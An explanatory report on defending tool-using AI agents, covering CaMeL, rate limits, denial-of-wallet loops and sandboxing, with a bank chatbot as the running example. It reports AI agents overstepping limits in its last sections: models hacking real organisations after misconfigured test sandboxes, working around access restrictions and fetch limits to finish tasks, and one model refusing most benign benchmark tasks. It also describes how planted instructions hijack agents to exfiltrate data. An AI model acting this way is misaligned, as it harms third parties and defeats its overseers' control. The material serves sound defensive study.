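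The general version has a single tool that can send any web request to any address. Its developers might have chosen this tool because it can do all three jobs and they wouldn't have to build another for a fourth.

| What the attacker can affect | Three narrow tools | One general web-request tool |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' accounts | No access | Access wherever an internal system trusts the chatbot's server or credential |
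| The bank's internal systems | Three services, through fixed kinds of request | Any web service the chatbot's server can connect to, including those closed to the public |
| The bank's records | New tickets in the customer's own name | Any change that a reachable system accepts |
| Load on the bank's back end | Repeated balance checks, branch lookups and tickets | Repeated requests of any kind, including ones that take a lot of computing work |
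| Outsiders | No contact | Requests to any public website, sent from the bank's own addresses |

Intrusion is the bigger danger in the general version because it may take only a few requests. Many internal systems accept connections only from approved addresses. The chatbot's server may well have one, since it needs to connect to internal systems. An outside attacker could then send requests to the bank's internal systems through that server.

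Outside websites face a smaller risk, because almost any site can handle one session that sends a request every few seconds. A thousand sessions might slow down a small site, and its owner would see the traffic coming from the bank. The attacker could also submit forms to other companies from the bank's IP addresses.

With the narrow tools, the jailbreak gives the customer little that the bank's app doesn't already offer. The ticket tool is the weak point, because a thousand sessions that each opened a ticket every five seconds would create 720,000 tickets an hour, and genuine customers would wait a very long time for an answer. The attacker might not need a jailbreak for this, because opening tickets is one of the chatbot's jobs. The bank would need to limit repeated use of the tool.

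Small design choices can also make a narrow tool riskier or a general tool safer. If the ticket tool emailed a confirmation to any address the model supplied, an attacker could use it to send mail from the bank to strangers. Sending confirmations only to the customer's registered address would prevent that. A general tool becomes much safer if the harness restricts it to three web addresses and checks every detail of each request, which makes it roughly equivalent to a set of narrow tools.

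### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, aims to stop prompt injections from controlling the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's email:

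1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It doesn't receive the email.
2. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract the account number and the amount, and make the payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the email as a variable that the privileged model never reads.
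4. To extract the account number, the program calls a quarantined model. This model reads the email but has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as another variable.
5. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from tagged values inherit the restrictions.
6. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

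If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the instruction may well change the quarantined model's output. But the plan contains no step that sends the list, and the email can't add one.

The email could still change the account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) stresses that separating the models doesn't by itself prevent this, because the agent still takes the planned steps but with the wrong data. CaMeL relies on the tags and policies to prevent it. The bank could, for example, refuse any payment whose account number came from an email and doesn't match the supplier's record.

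Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their system works through every path the program could take and tests rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})).$$

On every path, the program sends money only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source. Before the agent starts work, the system can also reject a plan that leaves out a required approval.

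CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a jailbreak. A malicious user can ask the privileged model for a harmful plan. CaMeL's policies still apply to each tool call, but they help only if the bank has written them to restrict users as well as third parties.

#### How many tasks agents still complete

CaMeL makes agents less useful, by amounts that vary widely between tests. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

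| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, several agents | Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| AgentDojo, several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| AgentDojo, several agents | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AgentDojo (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |

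Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with CaMeL. The table broadly supports this, but Fable 5's results are inconsistent. It refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks even when they contained no attack, so its small loss there was three of the remaining 45 tasks. On AssetOpsBench it lost 21 percentage points, four times as many as GPT-5.5.

Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model's plan allowed for it. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added this to the tool descriptions.

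Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, though a bank would want them. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Newer designs seem to reduce task completion less. SecureClaw completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed 64.3% and cut successful attacks from 21.2% to zero. CaMeL also cut them to zero, but it took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent, against 1.63 times for ToolFence. The developers of these systems ran the comparisons, so some caution is sensible. ToolFence did worse on a benchmark of long attacks, where 29.4% still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

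The benefit also depends on the model. In the tests with several agents, CaMeL cut successful injections from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it brought no measurable security gain on this benchmark, and GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks. CaMeL could still help GPT-5.5 against real attackers, who can adapt their methods, because the benchmark only tested attacks that were fixed in advance.

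#### Where the separation breaks down

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in these tests exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent requested information on job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction that ended up in the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent used CaMeL, but text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached the next as an instruction.

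The bank's ticket tool could cause the same problem if a back-office agent reads the tickets and treats them as instructions. A customer could then write a ticket to try to steer an agent with far more access than the chatbot. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending untrusted text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. With that change, none of their attacks succeeded.

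CaMeL's tags can also fail to mark secret information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a public label to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the label never gets a "secret" tag even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that its tracking covers such cases. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

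### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a specially built agent, but a developer can apply Meta's rule to a design on paper. An agent shouldn't have more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal a user's email needs a planted message, access to the inbox and a way to send the contents out. Removing any one of these stops this attack. Meta says an agent that needs to read untrusted messages, access private data and send data out shouldn't operate without supervision, such as human approval.

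An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems.

If the rule is read literally, even the narrow bank chatbot has all three properties: it reads messages from customers who may be malicious, it can look up a balance, and it can open a ticket. The bank could meet the rule by having an employee read each ticket before anyone acts on it. But the worst outcome with these tools is fairly mild, so the rule is more useful for raising questions than for measuring risk.

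The rule is also designed mainly to protect the agent's user. One of Meta's examples, a research assistant that browses the web without access to private data, satisfies the rule even though it is allowed to fill in forms and send a larger number of requests to any address. Such an agent has little private data to leak, but it could overload someone else's website. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges or help given to attackers, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

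### Harm that remains possible

Permission scoping can't block an action that the agent's job requires. If customers can make payments through a chatbot, a fooled chatbot can pay a criminal any amount below the payment limit. The unauthorised payments that CERT-In reported in India came through trusted business workflows of this kind.

Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. Changing a customer's address and ordering a new card are both routine, but a bank may want a delay between them. *Trident* therefore defines which sequences of calls a policy allows, as well as which individual calls.

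Stricter rules will block more attacks, but also more legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should measure not only the attacks prevented but also wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users. By that standard, a defence that stops every attack but lets the agent complete only 30% of its tasks is a poor choice for most businesses.

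A malicious third-party tool can get around checks on tool calls because its harmful code runs after the harness has approved a harmless-looking call. Hu and colleagues say such a tool could use stolen credentials to send large numbers of requests to outside services, which could disrupt them. They found that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many safe ones. Deployers should therefore install few outside tools, review their code and isolate them from anything they don't need.

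The deployer's limits don't help when the attacker is the deployer, as BabidiGhost's operator was. The only limits left are those in the systems that receive the requests, such as one-time login codes. OWASP recommends that those systems check every request themselves, which protects a bank from both its own chatbot and a stranger's agent.

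## Rate limits and budgets on outgoing requests

Permission scoping controls what an agent can do, but not how often. One support ticket from the bank's chatbot is harmless, but hundreds of thousands would overwhelm the support staff. Deployers therefore also need rate limits. A limit that counts the wrong thing can let through far more traffic than its owner expects.

### The token bucket

A common form of rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to send a request, not the pieces of words that a language model predicts. The bucket gains $r$ permits a second, up to a maximum of $b$. Each request uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the harness rejects further requests or makes them wait.

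The number of requests that can pass in any period of $T$ seconds is at most

$$b + rT,$$

because the bucket starts the period with no more than $b$ permits and gains no more than $rT$ during it. If $r$ is 1 per second and $b$ is 10, at most 70 requests can pass in a minute. An agent that has been idle can send ten at once, which is useful for opening a web page with several images, and then has to slow down to one a second.

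A limit of 60 requests per clock minute would be simpler, but an agent could send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. The target would then receive 120 requests in two seconds, while the token bucket would let through at most 12 in that time.

The harness can also require more permits for requests that make the server do more work. If a long database search uses ten permits, the same bucket allows one search every ten seconds on average. The deployer has to estimate how many permits each kind of request should use, because the work happens on someone else's server.

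The limit protects that server only if the harness counts each outgoing request, not each tool call. Otherwise, 70 tool calls that each send 5,000 requests would produce 350,000 requests in a minute. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, enforces its own budgets by counting actual requests to the model. It uses a proxy, a program that the traffic must pass through, to count them and refuse any that would exceed the limit.

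Limiting the messages that users send to a chatbot is even less precise. The security company ReversingLabs quotes Eilon Cohen's warning that one request from a user "can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes".

### Where to apply the limit

Suppose an AI provider gives every account its own bucket with $r = 1$. If 10,000 accounts contact the same bank, the bank can receive 10,000 requests a second even though every account stays within its limit. This can happen without any attackers, because thousands of worried customers might ask their agents to check the bank's website after a rumour that it is in trouble.

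The provider can prevent this only by adding up the requests to each destination across all its users.

| Limit | What it controls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | How much one account can send | Many accounts contacting the same target |
| Per tool | Total use of a risky tool, such as one that sends email | The same target contacted through other tools |
| Per destination, across all users | The load on one website or interface | Small amounts of harm to many targets |
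| Overall | All the traffic that the provider's agents send | Most of that traffic going to one target |

A provider can use all four, so that a request passes only if every relevant bucket has a permit. The overall limit alone does little to protect the bank, because a large provider might reasonably allow 100,000 requests a second in total, far more than most single websites could handle.

A suitable limit per destination is hard to choose. Fifty requests a second might be trivial for a large bank but too many for a village library, so the provider could start with a low limit and raise it for sites that can clearly handle more. The provider also has to decide what counts as one destination, since a bank's website and app may have different addresses but depend on the same servers.

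An attacker could exploit a shared limit by using up all 50 permits every second, which would stop other customers' agents from reaching the bank. Limiting each user to one request a second makes this harder, because the attacker would need at least 50 accounts.

#### Keeping one count across many agents

A large provider runs its agents on many machines. If 200 machines each allow 50 requests a second to the bank without sharing a count, the bank can again receive 10,000 a second.

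Agents that share a count of remaining permits can exceed the limit if two of them check it at the same moment, because both may see one permit left and both may use it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of error with spending limits. Several agents sharing a counter overspent in all 30 runs when they didn't take turns using it, but never overspent when the counter made them take turns.

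An agent could also get around its limit by starting other agents, if each one received a new budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a sub-agent. The developers fixed this in the next version. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and every agent above it in the chain.

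Even a perfect count covers only one provider's requests. If five providers each allow 50 requests a second to the same bank, their agents can together send 250 a second, and only the bank can see the total.

### Limits for a tool that fetches web pages

ChatGPT's flawed crawler accepted lists of web links of any length. Suppose an agent calls a similar tool every five seconds with a list of 5,000 addresses, all on one small website. The next table adds four controls one at a time and shows the average number of requests the website receives per second. Suppose also that half the addresses on each list are repeats, and that the thousand sessions belong to different users.

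| Controls in place | One session | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| At most 20 addresses per call | 4 | 4,000 |
| Also remove duplicate addresses | 2 | 2,000 |
| Also limit each user to 1 request a second | 1 | 1,000 |
| Also limit this website to 5 requests a second across all users | 1 | 5 |

The fan-out cap has by far the largest effect on a single session. But with the first three controls on, a thousand sessions can still send 1,000 requests a second, enough to cause trouble for a small site. If the website's bucket holds 20 permits, the site receives at most 320 requests in a minute with all the controls on, compared with 60 million with no controls.

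Removing duplicate addresses takes almost no work, but it helps only when the lists contain repeats. The harness should also convert addresses to a standard form before comparing them, because two differently written addresses can lead to the same page.

A step limit caps the number of calls an agent can make in one task. If the limit is 30 calls and each call can contain up to 20 addresses, the agent can send at most 600 requests per task, provided the tool doesn't retry failed ones.

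If the model, the harness and the networking software each try a failed request three times, a single lookup can produce 27 requests. It is better to let only one of them retry, waiting longer before each new attempt.

#### Reacting to a struggling website

Fixed limits stay the same even when a website is overloaded or failing. A circuit breaker automatically stops requests when too many of them fail. For example, the harness could pause all requests to a site for ten minutes if half of the last 20 failed or timed out. During the worst of the Wikidata outage, a rule like this could have paused many of the programs adding to the load.

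A web server can also respond to excessive traffic with the standard code 429, which means "too many requests" and may include how long to wait. The harness should enforce the slowdown itself, since a jailbroken model might ignore the code, and should apply it to every session that uses the site. If only the session that received the code slows down, the other 999 will keep sending requests at the same rate.

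It is also useful to limit how many requests an agent can have open to one site at the same time, because the agent then slows down automatically when the server does. By Little's law, a limit of $L$ open requests that take $s$ seconds each keeps the rate at or below $L/s$ requests per second. With a limit of ten, an agent could load up to 500 pages a second if each took 0.02 seconds, but could run only one database search every two seconds if each took 20 seconds.

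The limit of five requests a second in the table isn't always safe. If every request were a 20-second search, about 100 would be in progress at once, a quarter of the 400 that the server in the earlier example could handle. A provider should therefore limit both the rate and the number of open requests.

### Agents drawn into costly loops

An agent may also repeat calls because a tool leads it into a loop. Most of the 2026 research on these loops examines the harm to the deployer, who pays for the text that the model reads and writes. An attack that runs up this bill is called a denial of wallet.

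Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious tool servers that led agents through a series of unnecessary, very long calls before returning the correct answer. They tested six models in a simulator. In the worst case, a model wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, a 658-fold increase. In the mildest case, the increase was about 66-fold. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work running on the same computers.

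The agents usually still completed their tasks, so a deployer who checked only the answers would have noticed nothing wrong. Safety monitors that read the whole conversation flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because they check for harmful content and these conversations contained only an ordinary task done in a slow, wordy way.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied another way to run up the bill. An agent normally keeps each tool result in its context, so the model reads it again at every later step. If the context starts with $P$ tokens and each result adds $D$, then $n$ model calls read a total of

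$$nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}D$$

tokens. If $P$ and $D$ are both 1,000, ten calls read 55,000 tokens and twenty calls read 210,000. An attacker who controls a tool's results can therefore make the agent much more expensive by padding them and encouraging it to keep going.

In the most extreme of 243 sessions, the agent read 14,293 times as much text as in its first model call. The most expensive attack session cost only \$3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with normal sessions of exactly four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by just 25% to 31%. Most of the danger comes from letting the agent run for a long time. In a more realistic deployment, *Clawdrain* (2026) found a six- to sevenfold increase in tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues.

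Overspending doesn't require an attacker either. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of it from the public bug reports of 21 software projects. In the wider collection of 110 reports, which also covers missing features, the largest group involved agents that kept retrying. One user lost about \$2,150. Khan searched specifically for budget problems, so the collection shows that they recur in different projects but not how common they are.

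#### Stopping the loops

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the amount of text in the context, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and the money spent. The harness checks these four limits before each new model call. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them under each of the strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

Few tools come with anything similar. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen public code repositories of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Only 17 contained any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. Deployers may have added limits that don't appear in the public code. The maintainers of the standard's Python toolkit told the researchers that the application using the tools is responsible for controlling what goes back into the model's context.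 That seems right, because an attacker may run the tool server.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter budget. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough of the budget to cover the most that the call could cost. Afterwards it deducts the actual cost and returns the rest. No call can cost more than the amount reserved for it, so total spending can't exceed the budget.

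Each part of a task gets a budget only once, so the agent can't get a new one by restarting or changing its plan. A small separate budget covers recovery from errors and never refills. The gateway also stops the agent after too many identical calls, repeated errors or steps without progress. It judges progress from business records, such as the status of an order, because a malicious tool could falsely report progress.

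The guarantee depends on knowing the maximum cost of a call in advance. Khan notes that some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover, so a reservation for a reasoning model could be too small.

### Protecting third parties as well as the deployer

In Zhou's and Zhang's experiments, the extra calls went to tools that the simulated attacker controlled, so no outside system received a flood of traffic. A large increase in tokens also doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in requests. Zhou and colleagues gave their attack a budget of six tool calls, so even the 658-fold increase in tokens would have meant only a few requests to an outside website.

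A spending limit is poor protection for a bank because extra outgoing requests cost the deployer almost nothing. The same ten-cent budget might pay for ten requests or 50,000.

Step limits carry over better, as long as the deployer also limits how many requests each step can make. Together, these limits set a firm maximum number of requests per task. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and tool calls often failed to stop their attack, which used as much of the allowance as it could. This matters less for a third party, because a low enough maximum keeps the traffic harmless even if the attack continues.

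Chen's method of reserving permits in advance would also work for outgoing requests. The harness could reserve 20 permits before fetching 20 addresses and return any it didn't use. Checking afterwards is riskier. Zhang's spending limit blocks further calls only after the total has passed the threshold, and in one test a session with a ten-cent limit cost 10.5 cents. Half a cent hardly matters, but an extra call that sends 5,000 requests might.

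OWASP's guidance has moved towards limits that would protect both the application and the outside systems it calls. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes applications that let users run a model without adequate controls. The harms it lists fall mainly on the application's owner: an unusable service, an unaffordable bill or a stolen copy of the model. It recommends quotas for each user, timeouts, and limits on queued and total actions.

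Infosecurity Magazine reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the changes by the security firm Citadelo, says that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough by itself. It recommends hard spending caps, along with circuit breakers for loops, fan-out and long chains of agents.

Deployers have a reason to adopt the spending caps, since they pay the bill. They have less reason to limit traffic to each destination, because overloading someone else's website doesn't affect them until its owner complains. A provider may therefore need to set that limit itself for all its customers.

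### Slow intrusions and interrupted work

Rate limits do little to stop intrusions, which may take only a few requests. A limit of one request per second still allows 86,400 a day, so it could have let through the thousands of requests in Anthropic's espionage case within a day.

A limit low enough to stop an intruder would also stop most useful agents. Even much looser limits can interrupt legitimate work. Zhang's moderate settings, which allow five tool-using turns in a row, cut off all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the turn limit only if the context was growing suspiciously fast, it interrupted none of them, and the system still stopped all 41 attacks. But the ten-cent spending limit still cut off seven of the tasks.

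In another test, agents with a fixed ten-cent budget completed 13 of 24 tasks. The limit interrupted nine of the others, each time after the agent had reached nine of its ten milestones, so a slightly low limit can waste most of the work on a task. A second version released up to 16 cents as the harness confirmed progress, and its agents completed 22 tasks. This version also had a larger budget, so the test doesn't show that checking progress helped.

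Gradual limits give people a chance to step in before the agent loses its work. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating software-writing agents, recommends issuing a warning at 80% of the budget, slowing the agent at 90% and stopping it at 100%. During its trials, one runaway agent spent about \$15 before anyone noticed.

Some legitimate jobs need an exception. A bank's engineers may want an agent to test whether the bank's app can handle a busy payday, but a limit per destination would block the traffic this test requires. The provider could raise the limit for a few hours, but only for systems that the bank has proved it owns.

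All these limits work only if the harness detects each request. It may not detect requests sent by a program that the agent starts from a shell. To count or block them, the deployer has to control the program's network connection.

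## Sandboxing and control of network access

Deployers can control a program's network access by running it in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. A sandbox limits what is available, and the operating system enforces those limits regardless of what the model writes.

### What a sandbox confines

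Suppose a developer at a bank asks a coding agent to fix an error in the bank's mobile app. The agent has to read the app's code, change it and run some tests. It doesn't need access to the developer's email, the passwords saved on the laptop or the bank's live payment system.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, by default lets shell commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The commands can still read almost everything else on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks those files.

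The limits must also cover any program that a sandboxed program starts, or the sandboxed program could escape them by launching another. Claude Code's sandbox applies the same limits to every process that a command starts.

Credentials need separate treatment because some programs can't work without them. Claude Code can hide a password from sandboxed programs or give them a placeholder. Software outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real password when a request leaves for an approved site, so the program can log in without holding the password.

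A sandbox can also restrict network connections. Network and file restrictions depend on each other. A program that could rewrite the agent's settings might give itself a connection that the network rules block, so Claude Code's sandbox prevents changes to those settings even in folders where programs are otherwise allowed to write. A program that can read a password file does much less harm if it cannot send the password out.

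### Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines

To open a file or send network traffic, a program normally makes a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main sandboxing methods differ in how they handle these requests.

| Method | What it isolates | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections | Little memory, and a start time often below a second | Shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program out |
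| System-call filter | Refuses chosen kinds of request to the kernel | Almost no memory or delay, but a lot of work to choose the rules | Breaks programs that need a refused call, and usually can't tell one website from another |
| Small virtual machine | Gives a program a simulated computer with its own kernel | More memory, a somewhat slower start and more awkward file sharing | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine may let a program out |

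Developers often combine isolation methods. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox separates files and network connections much as a container does, and users can add a system-call filter that blocks one way of reaching other programs on the same machine. OpenAI recommends running agents' code on isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

The stronger sandbox is probably worthwhile for a company that runs code for thousands of strangers, since one escape could expose other customers. A developer working alone on a laptop might reasonably choose a lighter one.

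However, none of these methods protects a bank if the sandbox has an open internet connection. A program in a virtual machine can send requests about as fast as the same program outside it. A simple container without a connection is safer for the bank than the best virtual machine with one.

### Code without a connection

If the sandbox has no outside connection, the second condition for an attack, that a tool can reach the target, isn't met. A completely jailbroken model can still write a program to flood the bank, and the harness can run it, but every request fails on the agent's own machine. In the earlier traffic formula, the fan-out that reaches the bank is zero, so the traffic rate is zero however many sessions run. The program can't break in either, because it can't reach the login page.

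Sandboxing controls an agent's network access only if it covers every route to the network. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. The list of sites that shell commands may contact therefore doesn't restrict that tool. Tools that users add from other sources can also run on the machine with the user's full access. To put one boundary around all of these, a deployer can run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests.

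An agent cut off from the internet can still read stored copies of web pages. When OpenAI uses its own coding agent, Codex, the agent fetches pages only from a cache, a store of copies that OpenAI already holds. Reading the stored copy of a bank's home page a thousand times puts no load on the bank. But the copy may be out of date, and the agent can't use it to check a balance or make a payment.

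### One permitted and one blocked connection

Many agents need some live network access, so deployers use an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all outgoing connections must pass through. With a default-deny rule, the proxy refuses connections to any destination that isn't on its allowlist. Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox this way.

Suppose the bank's developer has allowed one destination, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made code. The agent needs a package from it to run the app's tests:

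1. The download program asks the proxy for a connection to the registry.
2. The proxy compares the registry's name with the allowlist and finds a match.
3. It looks up the registry's numerical address and checks that the name doesn't lead back to the developer's own machine.
4. It opens the connection and passes the data along. The package arrives in the sandbox.

Now suppose a jailbroken model writes a program that tries passwords on the bank's live login page:

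1. The program asks the proxy for a connection to the login page.
2. The proxy finds no match and returns an error.
3. The harness adds the name of the refused site to the result that the model reads.
4. If the program ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly, it finds no route out of the sandbox.

When the proxy blocks a request to a bank, the bank receives nothing and can't know that anyone tried. The deployer can find the attempt in the proxy's log, if it keeps one. A coding agent that repeatedly requests a bank's login page is worth investigating, even if every request was blocked.

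The first time a command needs a site outside the allowlist, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and can grant it. A company can prevent this by locking the allowlist, so that the proxy refuses unlisted sites without asking anybody.

The proxy is also a good place to apply rate limits, but it can badly undercount requests. One encrypted connection can carry many requests, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. If a program sent 5,000 requests over ten encrypted connections, such a proxy would count only the ten connections. To limit requests, the deployer needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or a cap on connections and data low enough that the undercount doesn't matter.

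### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Two well-known coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, have opposite defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, and on a user's own computer the operating system typically confines it to the current project. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Without it, commands have the machine's ordinary network connection, and the main protection is a set of permission rules that determine which commands need the user's approval.

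| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On by default | Off by default, and unavailable when run directly on Windows |
| Network access for shell commands | Off by default | Open without the sandbox; with it, no sites are allowed in advance |
| What a user can switch off | The sandbox and the approval prompts | The sandbox, for all commands or only for chosen ones |
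| What a company can lock | Which sandbox modes its staff may use | Whether the sandbox is on, and which sites it allows |

Codex's default is better for outsiders such as the bank, because the agent's programs can't contact anyone if the user never changes the settings. Anthropic's choice avoids breaking ordinary work. Most database programs, for example, can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved site, because they don't use the proxy. But once the sandbox is on, Claude Code can run most confined commands without asking about each one, which reduces approval fatigue.

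*Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) describes three settings for Codex's sandbox. The strictest only lets the agent inspect files, unless the user approves more. The middle setting lets it change files in the project but keeps network access off. The last removes all restrictions on files and network access, and OpenAI included the word "danger" in its name. The paper also lists a single option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and recommends it only inside a hardened container. That makes sense because the container then replaces the sandbox as the boundary.

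Some gaps in Claude Code's sandbox can open without anyone deciding to allow them. If a required component is missing, the agent by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to rerun it outside. The user's settings determine who approves the request, and in the most permissive mode nobody does. In that mode, sandboxed commands can also contact sites outside the allowlist unless someone has locked it. A company can close these gaps by requiring the sandbox, forbidding reruns outside it and locking the allowlist centrally, and a bank that gives coding agents to hundreds of developers has good reason to do all three.

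Who controls these settings matters more for safety than the settings themselves. On a personal computer, the sandbox protects the user from prompt injections and the model's mistakes, but a malicious user can turn it off. Codex's command-line version is open source, so that user could also rewrite its checks. When a provider runs the agent on its own servers, the user can't access the sandbox's settings.

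### What test agents did with internet access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

Android Authority reported that one of the models scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an organisation before it identified the system as real and stopped. The models were doing the kind of work the tests required, without a jailbreak. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests.

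Unwanted connections are much harder to find afterwards than to block, as Anthropic's search for these cases shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. A set of records it had missed contained a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. A log of outgoing connections would probably have been much quicker to search, because any successful outside connection is a mistake in a test that should be offline.

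Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* suggests that misconfiguration was a bigger problem than weak sandboxes. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic also added a classifier for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

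The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. These were hacking challenges with the usual safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do this.

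#### The October 2026 report

More ordinary work could also lead to trouble. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
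- It got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

The incidents with less serious effects may still be more informative about everyday use. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the detailed examples came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, none of which involved an attack. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

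Other developers' agents have done much the same. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes one that was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and began testing for security weaknesses when it couldn't get them. Jack Cable, whose security company Corridor helped investigate such cases, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". That is only partly reassuring, since rudimentary methods were also enough for BabidiGhost.

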